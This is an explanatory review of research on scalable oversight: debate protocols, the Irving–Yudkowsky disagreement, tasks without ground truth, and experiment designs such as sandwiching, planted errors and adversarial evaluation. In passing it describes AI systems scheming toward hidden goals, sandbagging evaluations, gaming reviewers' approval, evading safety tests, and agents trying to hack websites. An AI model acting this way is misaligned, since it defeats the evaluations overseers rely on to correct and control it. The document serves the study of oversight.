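Requiring repeated checks can make a person more likely to reject true claims. Suppose a check catches half of all false claims, a person performs it correctly 90% of the time, and δ is 5%. Then q̄ is 0.55, and five passes bring the score to 19.9. The score must reach 20, so she needs a sixth pass. The chance that she performs all six checks correctly may be only 0.9⁶, or 53%. The theory therefore can't guarantee that she will accept a true claim much more than half of the time, even if the model answers perfectly.

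Small checks also don't always save work. If one of 100 requirements conflicts, picking one at random to check each time takes 299 checks to bring the risk of missing the conflict down to 5%, even if the organiser never makes a mistake. She would do better to check all 100 once. Random checks save work when a false claim has to fail in many places, or when a test makes it likely to fail wherever the error is. One such test checks the product of two large tables of numbers by multiplying both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of numbers. A wrong product passes at most half of the time.

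The paper compares five of these tests with multiplying the tables out by hand, for the same total effort. The risk of accepting a wrong product is at most 3.3% with the five tests and 6.2% with the full calculation, because a person can easily make a mistake in a long calculation. These figures depend on how difficult each task is assumed to be. If the full calculation is assumed to be half as difficult, its risk falls to 3.4%, and it is less likely than the five tests to reject a right answer.

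The guarantee depends on q and c, which each application has to supply. Psychologists could measure c by planting errors and counting how many of them people miss, though a persuasive model might lower it. For the schedule, q follows from the random draw. For the patient's question, it is unclear what would serve as the list. She could write down ten things to check, but if she had never heard of the relevant risk, all ten could be true and the advice still wrong. The model could suggest the list instead, but in Xu's experiment GPT-5-mini divided up a conversation with a malicious tutor and left out the one question that mattered.

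The proposal covers only statements that are definitely true or false, and nobody has yet tried it with people. In simulations with a second model as the verifier, answers that survived questioning without revision were more accurate for some pairs of models but not for others. The paper also cites experiments from 2020 in which human judges each saw a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

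### The case for expecting failure

In August 2026 Irving, by then chief scientist of the alignment organisation Resolution, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky at the ILIAD III conference. Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Each began by stating beliefs while the other showed with his hand how strongly he disagreed (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Yudkowsky expected superalignment, the alignment of AI far more capable than people, to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

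Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a sound theorem about M(H) would not refute it. Somebody would still have to choose the right protocol, check its assumptions, and refuse to use it where those assumptions fail. But the claim doesn't show that no protocol can work, and Irving is trying to find one with assumptions that people could check.

Yudkowsky had given more specific reasons in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of arguments. One is that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns perfectly from their feedback learns the errors too. Irving directly addresses that kind of worry with his assumption G, and he agrees that systematic error can make the whole scheme fail. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether that error can be usefully bounded. Experiments can measure error rates for present judges and debaters, but a bound matters most for the questions that a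 much stronger model would choose to ask a person, and experiments can't sample those.

Yudkowsky also argues that no plan an AI could produce would be both powerful enough to make the world safe and simple enough for people to check. He is denying that checking is easier than producing in the one case where he thinks it matters. The evidence from puzzles and code supports Irving's side for tasks like those. Training may widen the range of tasks people can check, since the interactive-proof paper cites work in which models trained to convince a weaker verifier wrote solutions that hurried people could check more easily. But people can check a sudoku grid because its rules are complete. A plan for controlling a superintelligence would depend on how that system behaves in situations nobody has seen, and readers couldn't learn this from the plan's text, however they divided it up.

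The two positions differ on how bad failure would be, even where they agree on the error rates. In *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), Yudkowsky and several colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say they would expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to end in human extinction.

On that view, a 1% chance of accepting a false claim is a 1% chance of losing everything, and the developer can't retrain afterwards. UK AISI's sketch avoids this case by covering only low-stakes settings. Both sides' claims about debate can therefore be true even if they disagree about whether to build the system.

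Repeated use increases the risk of accepting a false claim. The interactive-proof bound covers one fixed claim, so reviewing a revised claim carries a new risk. If a model submits 14 different false claims and each has an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one gets through is 51%. An organiser can correct a mistake in a conference schedule by moving a panel. When a mistake can't be undone, experiments can show whether a method comes close to a given error rate, but they can't determine what rate is tolerable.

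Paul Christiano, who helped invent debate, stands somewhere between the two. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will work out a solution themselves. People, or models they trust, would then have to judge that solution, and Irving expects human judges to be too optimistic about this kind of research.

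## What it means for a task to have no ground truth

Researchers often say that a task has no ground truth when there is no answer key for it, as when someone judges an AI's plan for controlling superintelligence. The phrase covers very different tasks. Some have a correct answer that nobody knows, and others may have no single correct answer. What an experiment can measure depends on which kind of task it uses.

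### Five ways to lack an answer key

The correct answer to a forecast becomes known later. If a model predicts that a drug company will withdraw a painkiller within a year, anyone can score the prediction when the year is up. An experimenter can then measure accuracy and calibration as on an exam, although developers may have replaced the model by then.

Whether a million-line codebase contains a serious flaw is a matter of fact, but finding out could take a team of engineers months. An experimenter can count the flaws that reviewers report and check that each one is real, often by running the program on an input that makes it fail. Missed flaws are harder to count, because when a reviewer reports nothing, the code may be sound or the reviewer may have missed a flaw. Searching a small part of the code exhaustively would give a rough estimate of how many were missed.

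Other questions have answers that no expert can find, whatever the budget. For example, a model might have a hidden aim that it would pursue only if it had the power to succeed. Whether it has one is a fact about the model, but nobody can yet reliably read a model's aims from its internal workings. Experimenters can measure whether judges agree with each other and give the same answer when asked again, or they can test the judges' method on a model with an aim that researchers planted, but neither measures the judges' accuracy on the original question.

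According to *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about supervising AI on hard tasks, some tasks might not have one correct answer. Judging the quality of an essay or a research plan may be one of them. Two experts can agree on every fact about a plan and still rank it differently, because one cares about originality and the other about the chance of a usable result. An experimenter can still measure how often experts agree, and whether AI assistance moves a non-expert's verdict closer to theirs. An experimenter who fixes the criteria in advance can also score accuracy, but only by those criteria. Some questions about the plan may also have correct answers, such as whether the proposed sample is large enough to detect the expected effect.

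Other questions are about value, such as whether the patient with the blood-pressure tablets should take the painkiller if it carries a small risk for her but would let her go back to work. Doctors can estimate the risk, but they can't look up whether it is worth taking. An experimenter can measure what people prefer, how much their preferences differ, and whether they keep their judgment after thinking it over.

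Even these measurements are hard to interpret. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, point out that values depend on context, vary between people and cultures, and change over time. They also ask how talking to AI changes people's values. If the patient changes her mind after a long chat, the model may have helped her work out what she cares about or talked her into something. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, cite evidence that people don't always judge humans and AI systems alike. What the public would accept from a doctor is therefore an uncertain guide to what it would accept from a chatbot.

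### Crisp tasks and fuzzy ones

In 2024, the AI researcher Jan Leike divided tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI, builds on his distinction. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree about it. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Most work lies somewhere between the two.

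*Benchmarking real work*, a post about testing AI on software projects, gives two reasons why a task can be fuzzy. The goal may be unclear, or it may be clear but hard to check. A request to make a program easier to maintain can have both problems. Because such tasks are expensive to grade, benchmarks seldom include them and may therefore overstate how well models do on long projects.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though the exact criteria are difficult to write down. Bowkis and colleagues put much ordinary writing in the same category. People recognise good writing well enough for their ratings to be useful in training, which may be why models already write well.

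On one definition, a fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed, so that asking more people doesn't help. For example, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light waves travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, though they had little evidence for it. Polling more physicists in 1880 would have increased confidence in this mistaken belief.

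A judgement can be flawed only if the question has a correct answer. Calling a judgement flawed therefore makes sense for questions whose answers experts can't find, but it fits pure questions of value badly. It is also hard to know which tasks people judge wrongly, because showing this requires the answer they are missing. For example, belief in the aether was recognised as a mistake only once physics had abandoned the idea.

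Leike (2025), in *Alignment is not solved*, writes that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 studying oversight of hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which the team has labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve a model's reasoning don't help with them. If so, those tasks may be poor substitutes for the ones that matter.

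### Deciding whether a new system is safe

Bowkis and colleagues' main example is an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely a new AI system is to be scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to help research the safety of the next. People and agents run experiments and combine the results into an assessment, and the developer deploys the new system if the risk looks low enough.

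This plan could fail because the agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next system safe. In the second case, the developer at least knows the plan has failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and consider a third, in which agents that aren't scheming and people trying to be careful produce a convincing but wrong assessment.

Deciding whether the risk from an AI system is acceptable lacks ground truth for several reasons. No expert can directly establish whether the system is scheming, experts disagree about how much a given experiment shows, and how much risk to accept is a question of values.

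The obvious test would be to give the system a chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) compares the problem to testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients is the most direct test, but it may kill them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may show little about how it affects patients.

Safety researchers therefore rely on proxies, which are things they can measure in place of what they care about. They test whether a model answers honestly, look for signs of deception in its internal activity, or study weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Someone then has to judge how well the results apply to the new system. If a model behaves honestly in 10,000 test conversations, it may be honest or it may have recognised the tests, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

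Proxies can still be useful. Leike's preferred measure is automated auditing, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the conversation. He calls it very imperfect but says it guided real improvements in Anthropic's models during 2025. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that AI agents can reduce failures that benchmarks or auditing tools measure. The paper covers ten such failures and notes that the results may not carry over to open-ended research or last through extensive further training.

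Proxies have already missed what they were supposed to find in one experiment. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to tell production models from models that researchers had intentionally trained to be misaligned. The researchers knew which models were which, but a developer who ran the same evaluations on a new system would have seen only that it passed.

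### Five studies that share a flaw

An assessment usually combines many studies, and each could be misleading. Suppose a system is scheming, and each of five studies has a 10% chance of wrongly suggesting that it is safe. If the studies fail independently, the chance that all five mislead is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 0.001%

If all five rely on the same test of honesty, and can mislead only if that test doesn't work, then either all of them mislead or none do. The chance that all five mislead is then 10%, which is 10,000 times higher than if they misled independently.

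This makes a large difference to the assessment. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the system is scheming and assumes a safe system would always pass. After five reassuring studies, they should put the risk at about 0.001% if the studies are independent, but at about 9% if they share the flaw.

A partly shared flaw is nearly as damaging. If there is a 2% chance that the honesty test is broken, and the rest of each study's 10% chance of misleading comes from unrelated mistakes, the chance that all five mislead is still about 2%. Running fifty studies would not lower that chance, because extra studies protect only against the mistakes they don't share.

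Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. Each paper can be correct within its scope, including in how it states its own uncertainty. A reviewer who checks them one by one might find nothing wrong, because the mistake would arise only when someone treated them as ten independent reasons for confidence.

Studies can share flaws because the same AI model carried them out, because the same people reviewed them, or because the whole field uses the same methods. Some links are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique. Others may involve a whole group of papers even though no two of them seem related. The links can also change. For example, if a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every study that had ruled this out could become invalid at once.

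One could base the assessment on a few key studies instead, but if an agent chooses them, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement. Bowkis and colleagues think current oversight methods can't yet solve this problem. Debate, for instance, divides a claim into steps that fit together by simple logic, whereas a safety assessment has to combine uncertain estimates that depend on one another.

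### What gets through review

Reviewers remove the errors they are good at finding, so most of the errors that remain are kinds they are bad at finding. For example, a body of research might contain 100 errors, of which 80 are coding slips and 20 are unjustified conclusions. If reviewers catch 90% of the slips and 10% of the unjustified conclusions, 8 slips and 18 unjustified conclusions remain. Review has removed about three quarters of the errors, but the share that are unjustified conclusions has risen from a fifth to more than two thirds.

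Training agents on the reviewers' approval would further increase the share of bad conclusions, much as Zhou's model learned to win approval without becoming more accurate. Human scientists also write to please reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the pressure is stronger on AI agents. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, adds that people often have good evidence that a colleague is trying to do honest work, but may lack such evidence for an AI.

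Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent could save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. Agents also produce far more work than people can read. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at leading companies review less than 0.01% of what AI agents do internally, and that agents already summarise and filter the results of safety evaluations. People still make the final deployment decisions.

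### Whether correction would come in time

Science has made great progress without an answer key. Most physicists once believed in the aether, but Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. On this view, progress is possible even when individual judgements are poor, as long as later results expose the mistakes.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating research when they can run experiments or check it formally, as they can for much safety research. Their record is much weaker in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where they can only think and argue. He expects AI to speed up experimental work first, and suggests using that work to improve oversight of the rest. But he accepts that an overall safety assessment is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of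 risk.

Correction also depends on independent researchers making different mistakes. A commenter on Leike's post argues that a field staffed by copies of one model, or by a few closely related models, would lose much of this protection.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration usually corrects errors, though less reliably in psychology than in physics. They object that the correction may come too late. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without harming anyone, but a developer that wrongly believes a system is safe will deploy it, and may discover the mistake only through a catastrophe. Griffin points out that research on making AI more capable has less of this problem, because a bad idea eventually shows up in benchmark scores or profits, and the company can try again.

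The objection is strongest if developers can't recover from the first serious failure. Leike expects a more gradual path, in which developers need only build a system that is about as good as people at safety research and whose work people can still read, then let it help with stronger systems. Developers might be able to recover from mistakes along the way and learn from them. Pistillo and colleagues describe a series of incidents in 2026 in which companies lost control of AI agents to a limited extent. Some agents tried to hack government websites and other companies. These incidents give the gradual view some support because they exposed failures that developers could learn from.

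However, developers can learn most easily from agents that misbehave as soon as they can. A scheming system would have a reason to behave well until a failure could no longer be corrected, so a series of small, visible incidents is little evidence of whether such a system exists. Developers may also have little time to learn, because the companies expect AI agents to be building their successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want to measure how well oversight works before anyone depends on it, using tasks that are hard for the judge but whose answers someone else knows.

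## Experiments that build or hide a reference answer

Nobody has an answer key for an overall safety assessment, but a researcher can test oversight on a different task whose answer the judge can't access. The answer may come from an expert, a document the judge never sees, a later event, a program that checks the work, or an error the researcher planted. The result applies to safety assessments only if both tasks are hard to judge for similar reasons.

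### Experts as the answer key

In the sandwich design, experts score the results, and they can do this even for work that has no answer key, such as scientific reviews. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Several praised the AI reviewers for going through the code behind a paper. One described a problem that an AI had found in the code with the words "which if true would", so this scientist apparently scored the criticism without checking it.

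Experts also disagree, and averaging their scores doesn't always help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among certified mental-health experts to different but coherent clinical philosophies. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that disagreement in the answer key lowers the scores of both humans and AI. On questions where only 60% of experts choose the majority answer, a typical expert scores 60% against it. The paper recommends reporting results separately for questions with more and less agreement.

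Expert answer keys have a bigger problem once models are as good as the experts. If a key is right on 90% of questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 90%, while one that gave the experts' answers, mistakes included, would score 100%.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted, had even more mistakes than that. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) announced an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

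In September 2024, doctors could still improve models' answers to the questions in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test. By April 2025, two OpenAI models outscored unaided doctors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1, one of the two, also did the scoring, and it agreed with doctors about as often as they agreed with each other. If a doctor now marks one of these models' answers wrong, the doctor may be the one who is mistaken, and a test that uses doctors' judgments as the answer key can't reveal that.

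### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use the answers that specialists can still rule out. For example, if a patient's symptoms could come from the heart, kidneys, lungs or nerves, a heart specialist may be unable to name the cause but still be sure that it isn't the heart.

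For each question, the researchers pick one of the K options at random and ask the specialist responsible for it whether it is correct. A "yes" supplies the answer. A "no" only rules that option out, but the researchers can still count how often the model chose an option that a specialist had ruled out:

Accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × rate at which the model picks the ruled-out option

The estimate requires no correct answers. Its factor of K − 1 accounts for wrong answers that go unnoticed. The ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong options, so a wrong answer matches it only once in K − 1 times. With four options, a model that picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time is wrong 30% of the time, so its accuracy is 70%.

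It does need more data. To be as precise as n ordinary answers, it takes this many rulings:

n × (1 + (K − 2) / accuracy)

With four options and 70% accuracy, about 386 rulings are needed to replace 100 ordinary answers. The method needs far more rulings when there are many options and the model is usually wrong. In one test, a model sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right about a fifth of the time, so replacing each ordinary answer took about 71 rulings. On the smaller version of that dataset, the estimated accuracy was 10.8% from rulings, with a standard deviation of 16 points, and 19.4% from ordinary answers. On abstracts of medical papers, the two estimates were much closer, at 68.8% and 70.4%.

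Yin and colleagues generated all of these rulings from existing answer keys, so they tested the statistics without testing how real specialists would rule. Real specialists might hesitate over the same wrong options that the model tends to pick. Suppose each question has one such option, which the model picks 30% of the time, and the model otherwise answers correctly. If the specialists responsible for these options decline to answer half of the time, the options make up a fifth of the rulings instead of a third. The model then picks the ruled-out option 6% of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 82% instead of the true 70%.

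Yin and colleagues also used their estimate to choose between automatically designed AI workflows, and the chosen workflows did better than hand-designed ones on three tests. They think the method could extend to some open-ended problems, such as tracing a fault in a large online service, where each team of engineers can say that the fault isn't in its own component. That still requires a complete list of places where the fault could be, whereas a research plan can go wrong in ways that nobody has listed.

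### Hiding a document from the judge

In many debate experiments, researchers hid a story from the judge and scored the verdicts against an existing answer key. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* proposes similar tests in which the judge sees only part of what an agent did, as a stand-in for human limits.

Carro and colleagues chose not to hide anything from the judges, because hiding information reduces a capability gap to a single factor. They also recorded each judge's answer before the debate, so they could separate what the judge learned from what the judge already knew. Prior knowledge is also a problem in experiments with hidden texts if the judge has already read the story.

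Researchers measuring how much a document helps should also test an irrelevant one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had the same AI judge look for errors in answers and gave it no source, the right source, or a source of similar length for another question.

| Source shown | Errors found (%) | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 12.4 |
| Wrong source | 76.1 | 20.9 |
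| Right source | 92.3 | 7.5 |

The wrong source contained no information about the errors, but it made the judge flag more text, and some of the extra flags marked real errors by chance. In an experiment that measured only errors found, the wrong source would appear to help about half as much as the right one.

### Specifying software with a hidden target

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) hid the document from the model instead. They tested whether people without software training could get a model to write a professional specification for a website.

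One experiment used 37 real websites. A language model wrote a specification for each, which served as the hidden target. The user knows the target but starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform. The system divides the project into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, it asks the user to choose or rank a few options, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The system uses the replies to revise the rest of the tree, and then a model writes the full specification. The score is the share of the target's requirements that appear in this final specification.

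| Requirements met (%) | No conversation | Free conversation | Guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain with guided questions over free conversation (from 35.9% to 55.4%). But Gemini did worse with free conversation than with no conversation. Compared with whichever of those two conditions was better for each model, guided questions added 17 percentage points for GPT-5, nine for Gemini and two for Claude. The 54% figure also depends on how the scores are averaged. Zhou and colleagues scored five parts of each specification separately, and a plain average of the five gives Gemini a relative gain of 31%.

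Zhou and colleagues call this a sandwich experiment, but language models filled nearly all the roles. One played the non-expert user, and another replaced the expert who scores the result. On questions where human annotators agreed with each other, the simulated user gave the annotators' answer 68% of the time. Three AI judges agreed with one another on 87–90% of the scores, so they were consistent, but an expert might not have agreed with them. In the only test with a real user, one non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, and the scores rose as the user answered more questions.

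The score measures how much of one particular document the model recovered, not how good its specification is. In one of the real user's cases, a tool for monitoring website speed, the specification lost a point for leaving out a command-line version that the target included, though a specification without one might be just as good.

The user also knows from the start what the finished website should do. The experiment therefore tests whether guided questions help people convey what they want. Someone overseeing a research plan must also judge whether the plan would work.

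### Waiting for the outcome

Later events can also provide the reference answer. To avoid waiting for them, researchers can take a past situation, such as a political crisis, give the judge only information from before a cutoff date, and compare the judgement with what happened. The test fails if the judge remembers the outcome, which is a serious risk with any model whose training data extend past the cutoff. It also takes many forecasts to tell good judgement from luck, because a forecaster who correctly gives events a 70% chance will look wrong three times in ten.

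*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) applies this approach to research proposals, which usually have no reference answer. In a small blind test, an AI judge read only the text of two versions of an idea: the researchers' actual next version and a quick rewrite by a language model. On feasibility, the judge preferred the rewrite in 16 pairs and the researchers' version in eight, although the researchers had carried out their version and nobody had tried the rewrite. On overall quality, it preferred the researchers' version by 13 to 10. With only 26 pairs, neither difference is significant.

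The authors' next step is a weak reference answer for the quality of an idea, because they may have passed over a better one. It is much stronger for feasibility, since an idea that somebody has carried out is clearly feasible.

### Work that a machine can check

Experimenters can score judges' answers exactly on code, puzzles and maths, as long as the judges can't use the same check. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, for instance, judges saw a program and arguments about it but had to decide for themselves whether it worked.

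*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) used a simulator to establish reference answers for hardware code, which engineers use to design chips. Each of 114 specifications came with one correct module and one faulty one. Twelve models then saw the modules one at a time and had to say whether each met its specification, without running it.

Every faulty module had a correct counterpart, so Mahmud could count both missed faults and false alarms. Together, the models missed 59 faults and rejected 325 correct modules. GPT-4.1 caught 98% of the faults, which would look excellent in a study that used only faulty code, but it also rejected 59% of the correct modules.

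A judge can also reach the right verdict for a wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules but identified the real defect in only 41%. If researchers score only the verdicts, they count an objection as correct even when its reason is wrong, and an engineer who followed it would repair the wrong part.

Even a simulator can produce a wrong reference answer. Mahmud started with 120 pairs and found six in which the "faulty" module behaved like the correct one and had failed the test only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six pairs accounted for half of the faults the models had seemed to miss.

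Developers can train models on automatic checks for code and maths, so models may improve faster at these than at tasks nobody can check. Good oversight of code would then be weak evidence that oversight of research advice works. UK AISI wants a benchmark for research advice whose scores do not simply follow progress on checkable tasks.

### Planting errors

Researchers can create a partial answer key for work that has none by planting known errors in it. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, so someone reading only the edited paper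 would have to notice that the statement was missing.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. The best system made 512 comments and the worst made 125, and nobody checked how many of the comments about other problems were right. A system could therefore have raised its score by making more comments.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses one copy of each paper without planted errors to count false alarms. It spreads up to 12 planted errors over three other copies so that no copy has an unnatural number. But work with no planted errors may still have errors of its own. In tests for *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), some AI reviewers rejected as many as 40 of 69 pieces of code with no planted defect, and most of the objections were to real weaknesses in the code or its tests.

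*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested detection and false alarms separately. The researchers planted 90 mistakes and measured what share their AI checker found. They also took 60 published papers in which the checker had reported serious mistakes and reviewed all 316 of its reports by hand to see how many were real. The published papers are a fairer test of false alarms because their mistakes are natural, but this test can't show how many natural mistakes the checker missed.

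### Why a gain on planted errors can mislead

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher plants one flaw in each of 100 safety reports. Unaided people catch 40 of the flaws, an AI assistant alone catches 70, and people working with the assistant catch 65.

| Flaws caught | All 100 | The 70 the assistant finds | The 30 it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Assistant alone | 70 | 70 | 0 |
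| Assisted people | 65 | 62 | 3 |

A study that compared only assisted and unaided people would report a gain of 25 flaws, but it would not show that the assistant alone does better than the people it helps. Assistance also lowers people's correction rate, the share of the assistant's missed flaws that they catch, from 40% to 10%. Unaided people and the assistant, working separately, would find 82 of the flaws between them, compared with 73 for assisted people and the assistant.

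The result also depends on which flaws the researcher chose to plant. In this example, unaided people catch 40% of the flaws, whether or not the assistant finds them. Assisted people catch 89% of the flaws that the assistant finds but only 10% of those it misses. The assistant misses 30% of the flaws in the test. If it missed 70% of the flaws in real reports and these catch rates stayed the same, assisted people would find about 34% of the real flaws, fewer than the 40% they would find without help.

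Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones. Mahmud compared the two on 42 hardware designs, each with one version containing a planted bug and another containing a bug that a language model had made while writing the code. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. A planted bug typically changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug is in code written to look right. The planted bugs in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of students working with AI-written code, were also mostly small, local changes.

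Better planting methods can make errors look more natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts tried to distinguish bugs planted by a language model from natural ones, and the researchers found no evidence that the experts could do so reliably. However, planted bugs that look natural may still be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

Another option is to choose a task that naturally leads the model into an error. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals half an hour and an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, as the instructions stated. By default, the agent made up the missing information from some of the data and then predicted it from the same data, so the resulting accuracy of above 90% was meaningless. Eleven of the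 20 submissions contained this flaw.

The professionals then had to improve a plan and evaluate a finished analysis without AI, so that Ma and colleagues could measure their judgement separately from the agent's work. Those who had delegated more of the main task completed more of it but were also more likely to submit an invalid solution. The study had 20 participants, so it is better suited to suggesting explanations than testing them, but an ordinary user could easily encounter the error it focuses on.

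### Work made to be bad

Planted errors test an overseer only on flaws that the researcher thought of. Meta-level adversarial evaluation lets training search for them. Researchers train a version of the model to produce work that the overseer rates highly and that a more reliable hidden standard rates badly:

Reward = α × overseer's score − (1 − α) × true score

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, training rewards only the overseer's approval, as in an ordinary sandwich experiment. The lower α is, the more training rewards bad work. The researchers look for the worst work that still gets a normal rating from the overseer. If even that work is fairly good, the oversight is hard to fool, at least for this model.

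The true score could come from specialists who know far more than the overseer, which can be a whole system of people and AI assistants. In a test environment, the score could also come from a harmless but visible event, such as the deletion of a marked file, that stands in for damage nobody would notice.

A developer can run this kind of experiment on each new model before using it, and so doesn't have to assume that results from weaker models carry over to stronger ones. The experiment also tests whether the overseer would approve bad work. A sandwich experiment can miss this problem, since it may go well if the model tends to behave well anyway.

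The test can mislead if the stand-in is easier to notice than the failure it represents. A misaligned model might also deliberately underperform during the test, so that its developers underestimate what it could get past the overseer. The people who proposed the method think this problem is manageable in most settings but deserves serious work.

### Simulated overseers with known flaws

An experimenter who writes the overseer as a program knows exactly what is wrong with its judgement. One study did this with a simplified version of the game Codenames, in which a player gives a clue to lead a partner to the good words on a board and away from the bad ones. A small language model learned to give the clues, and a fixed program guessed the words. The true score was the number of good words the program guessed before its first bad one.

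The overseers were programs too, and their verdicts served as the model's reward. A negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words. A biased one considered all four but underestimated how closely two of them matched the clue.

The researchers compared three arrangements. In the simplest, the overseer predicted the score from the clue alone. In the second, the model also listed the good words it was aiming for, and the overseer decided whether the partner would guess them all. In the third, a critic model also pointed out bad words it expected the partner to guess first. The table gives true scores after training that also rewarded the model for misleading the overseer. A perfect overseer working from the clue alone produced a score of 3.29.

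| True score | Clue alone | With a list of targets | With a list and a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent overseer | 1.73 | 2.35 | 2.87 |
| Biased overseer | 1.46 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

With the clue alone, the negligent overseer gave the model a score of 4.00 when its true score was 1.73. The critic helped this overseer by pointing out words it would have skipped. It barely helped the biased overseer, which looked at the same words but misjudged them.

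This difference follows largely from how the researchers wrote the programs, and people's flaws are unlikely to be so clearly separated. A doctor who reads a chatbot's answer in a hurry may overlook one warning and misjudge another. To predict whether a critic would help her, a researcher would need to know how many of her mistakes are of each kind. The researcher could estimate this by planting errors in the answers and recording whether she looked at each flawed passage before approving it.

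## Experiments with no reference answer at all

Researchers can score whether judges find a planted error, even in a report that nobody can grade as a whole. Without a planted error, they can still check whether a judge's answers contradict each other, whether different judges agree, how much the judges' lists of flaws overlap, and which of two pieces of work the judges prefer. All of these measures can look good even when the judgements are wrong.

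### Answers that must fit together

Someone who can't tell whether an answer is right may still notice that it contradicts another answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this into a test for models that outperform people. They look for questions x₁, x₂ and so on with a known relation P, which guarantees a relation Q between the correct answers. A model f is consistent if its own answers always satisfy Q too:

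P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

For example, the patient could ask her chatbot how risky the painkiller is, then ask again in a new chat and add that she has kidney disease. Kidney disease makes many common painkillers more dangerous, so the estimated risk should not fall. If it does, at least one of the two estimates is wrong, though she can't tell which.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any person. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling changes nothing about the game, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. In 0.09% of 200,000 random positions, the evaluation moved by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Deliberately searching for contradictions found up to nine times as many as random sampling. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a legal test, GPT-3.5 denied bail but granted it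 when the researchers made the same suspect's criminal record worse.
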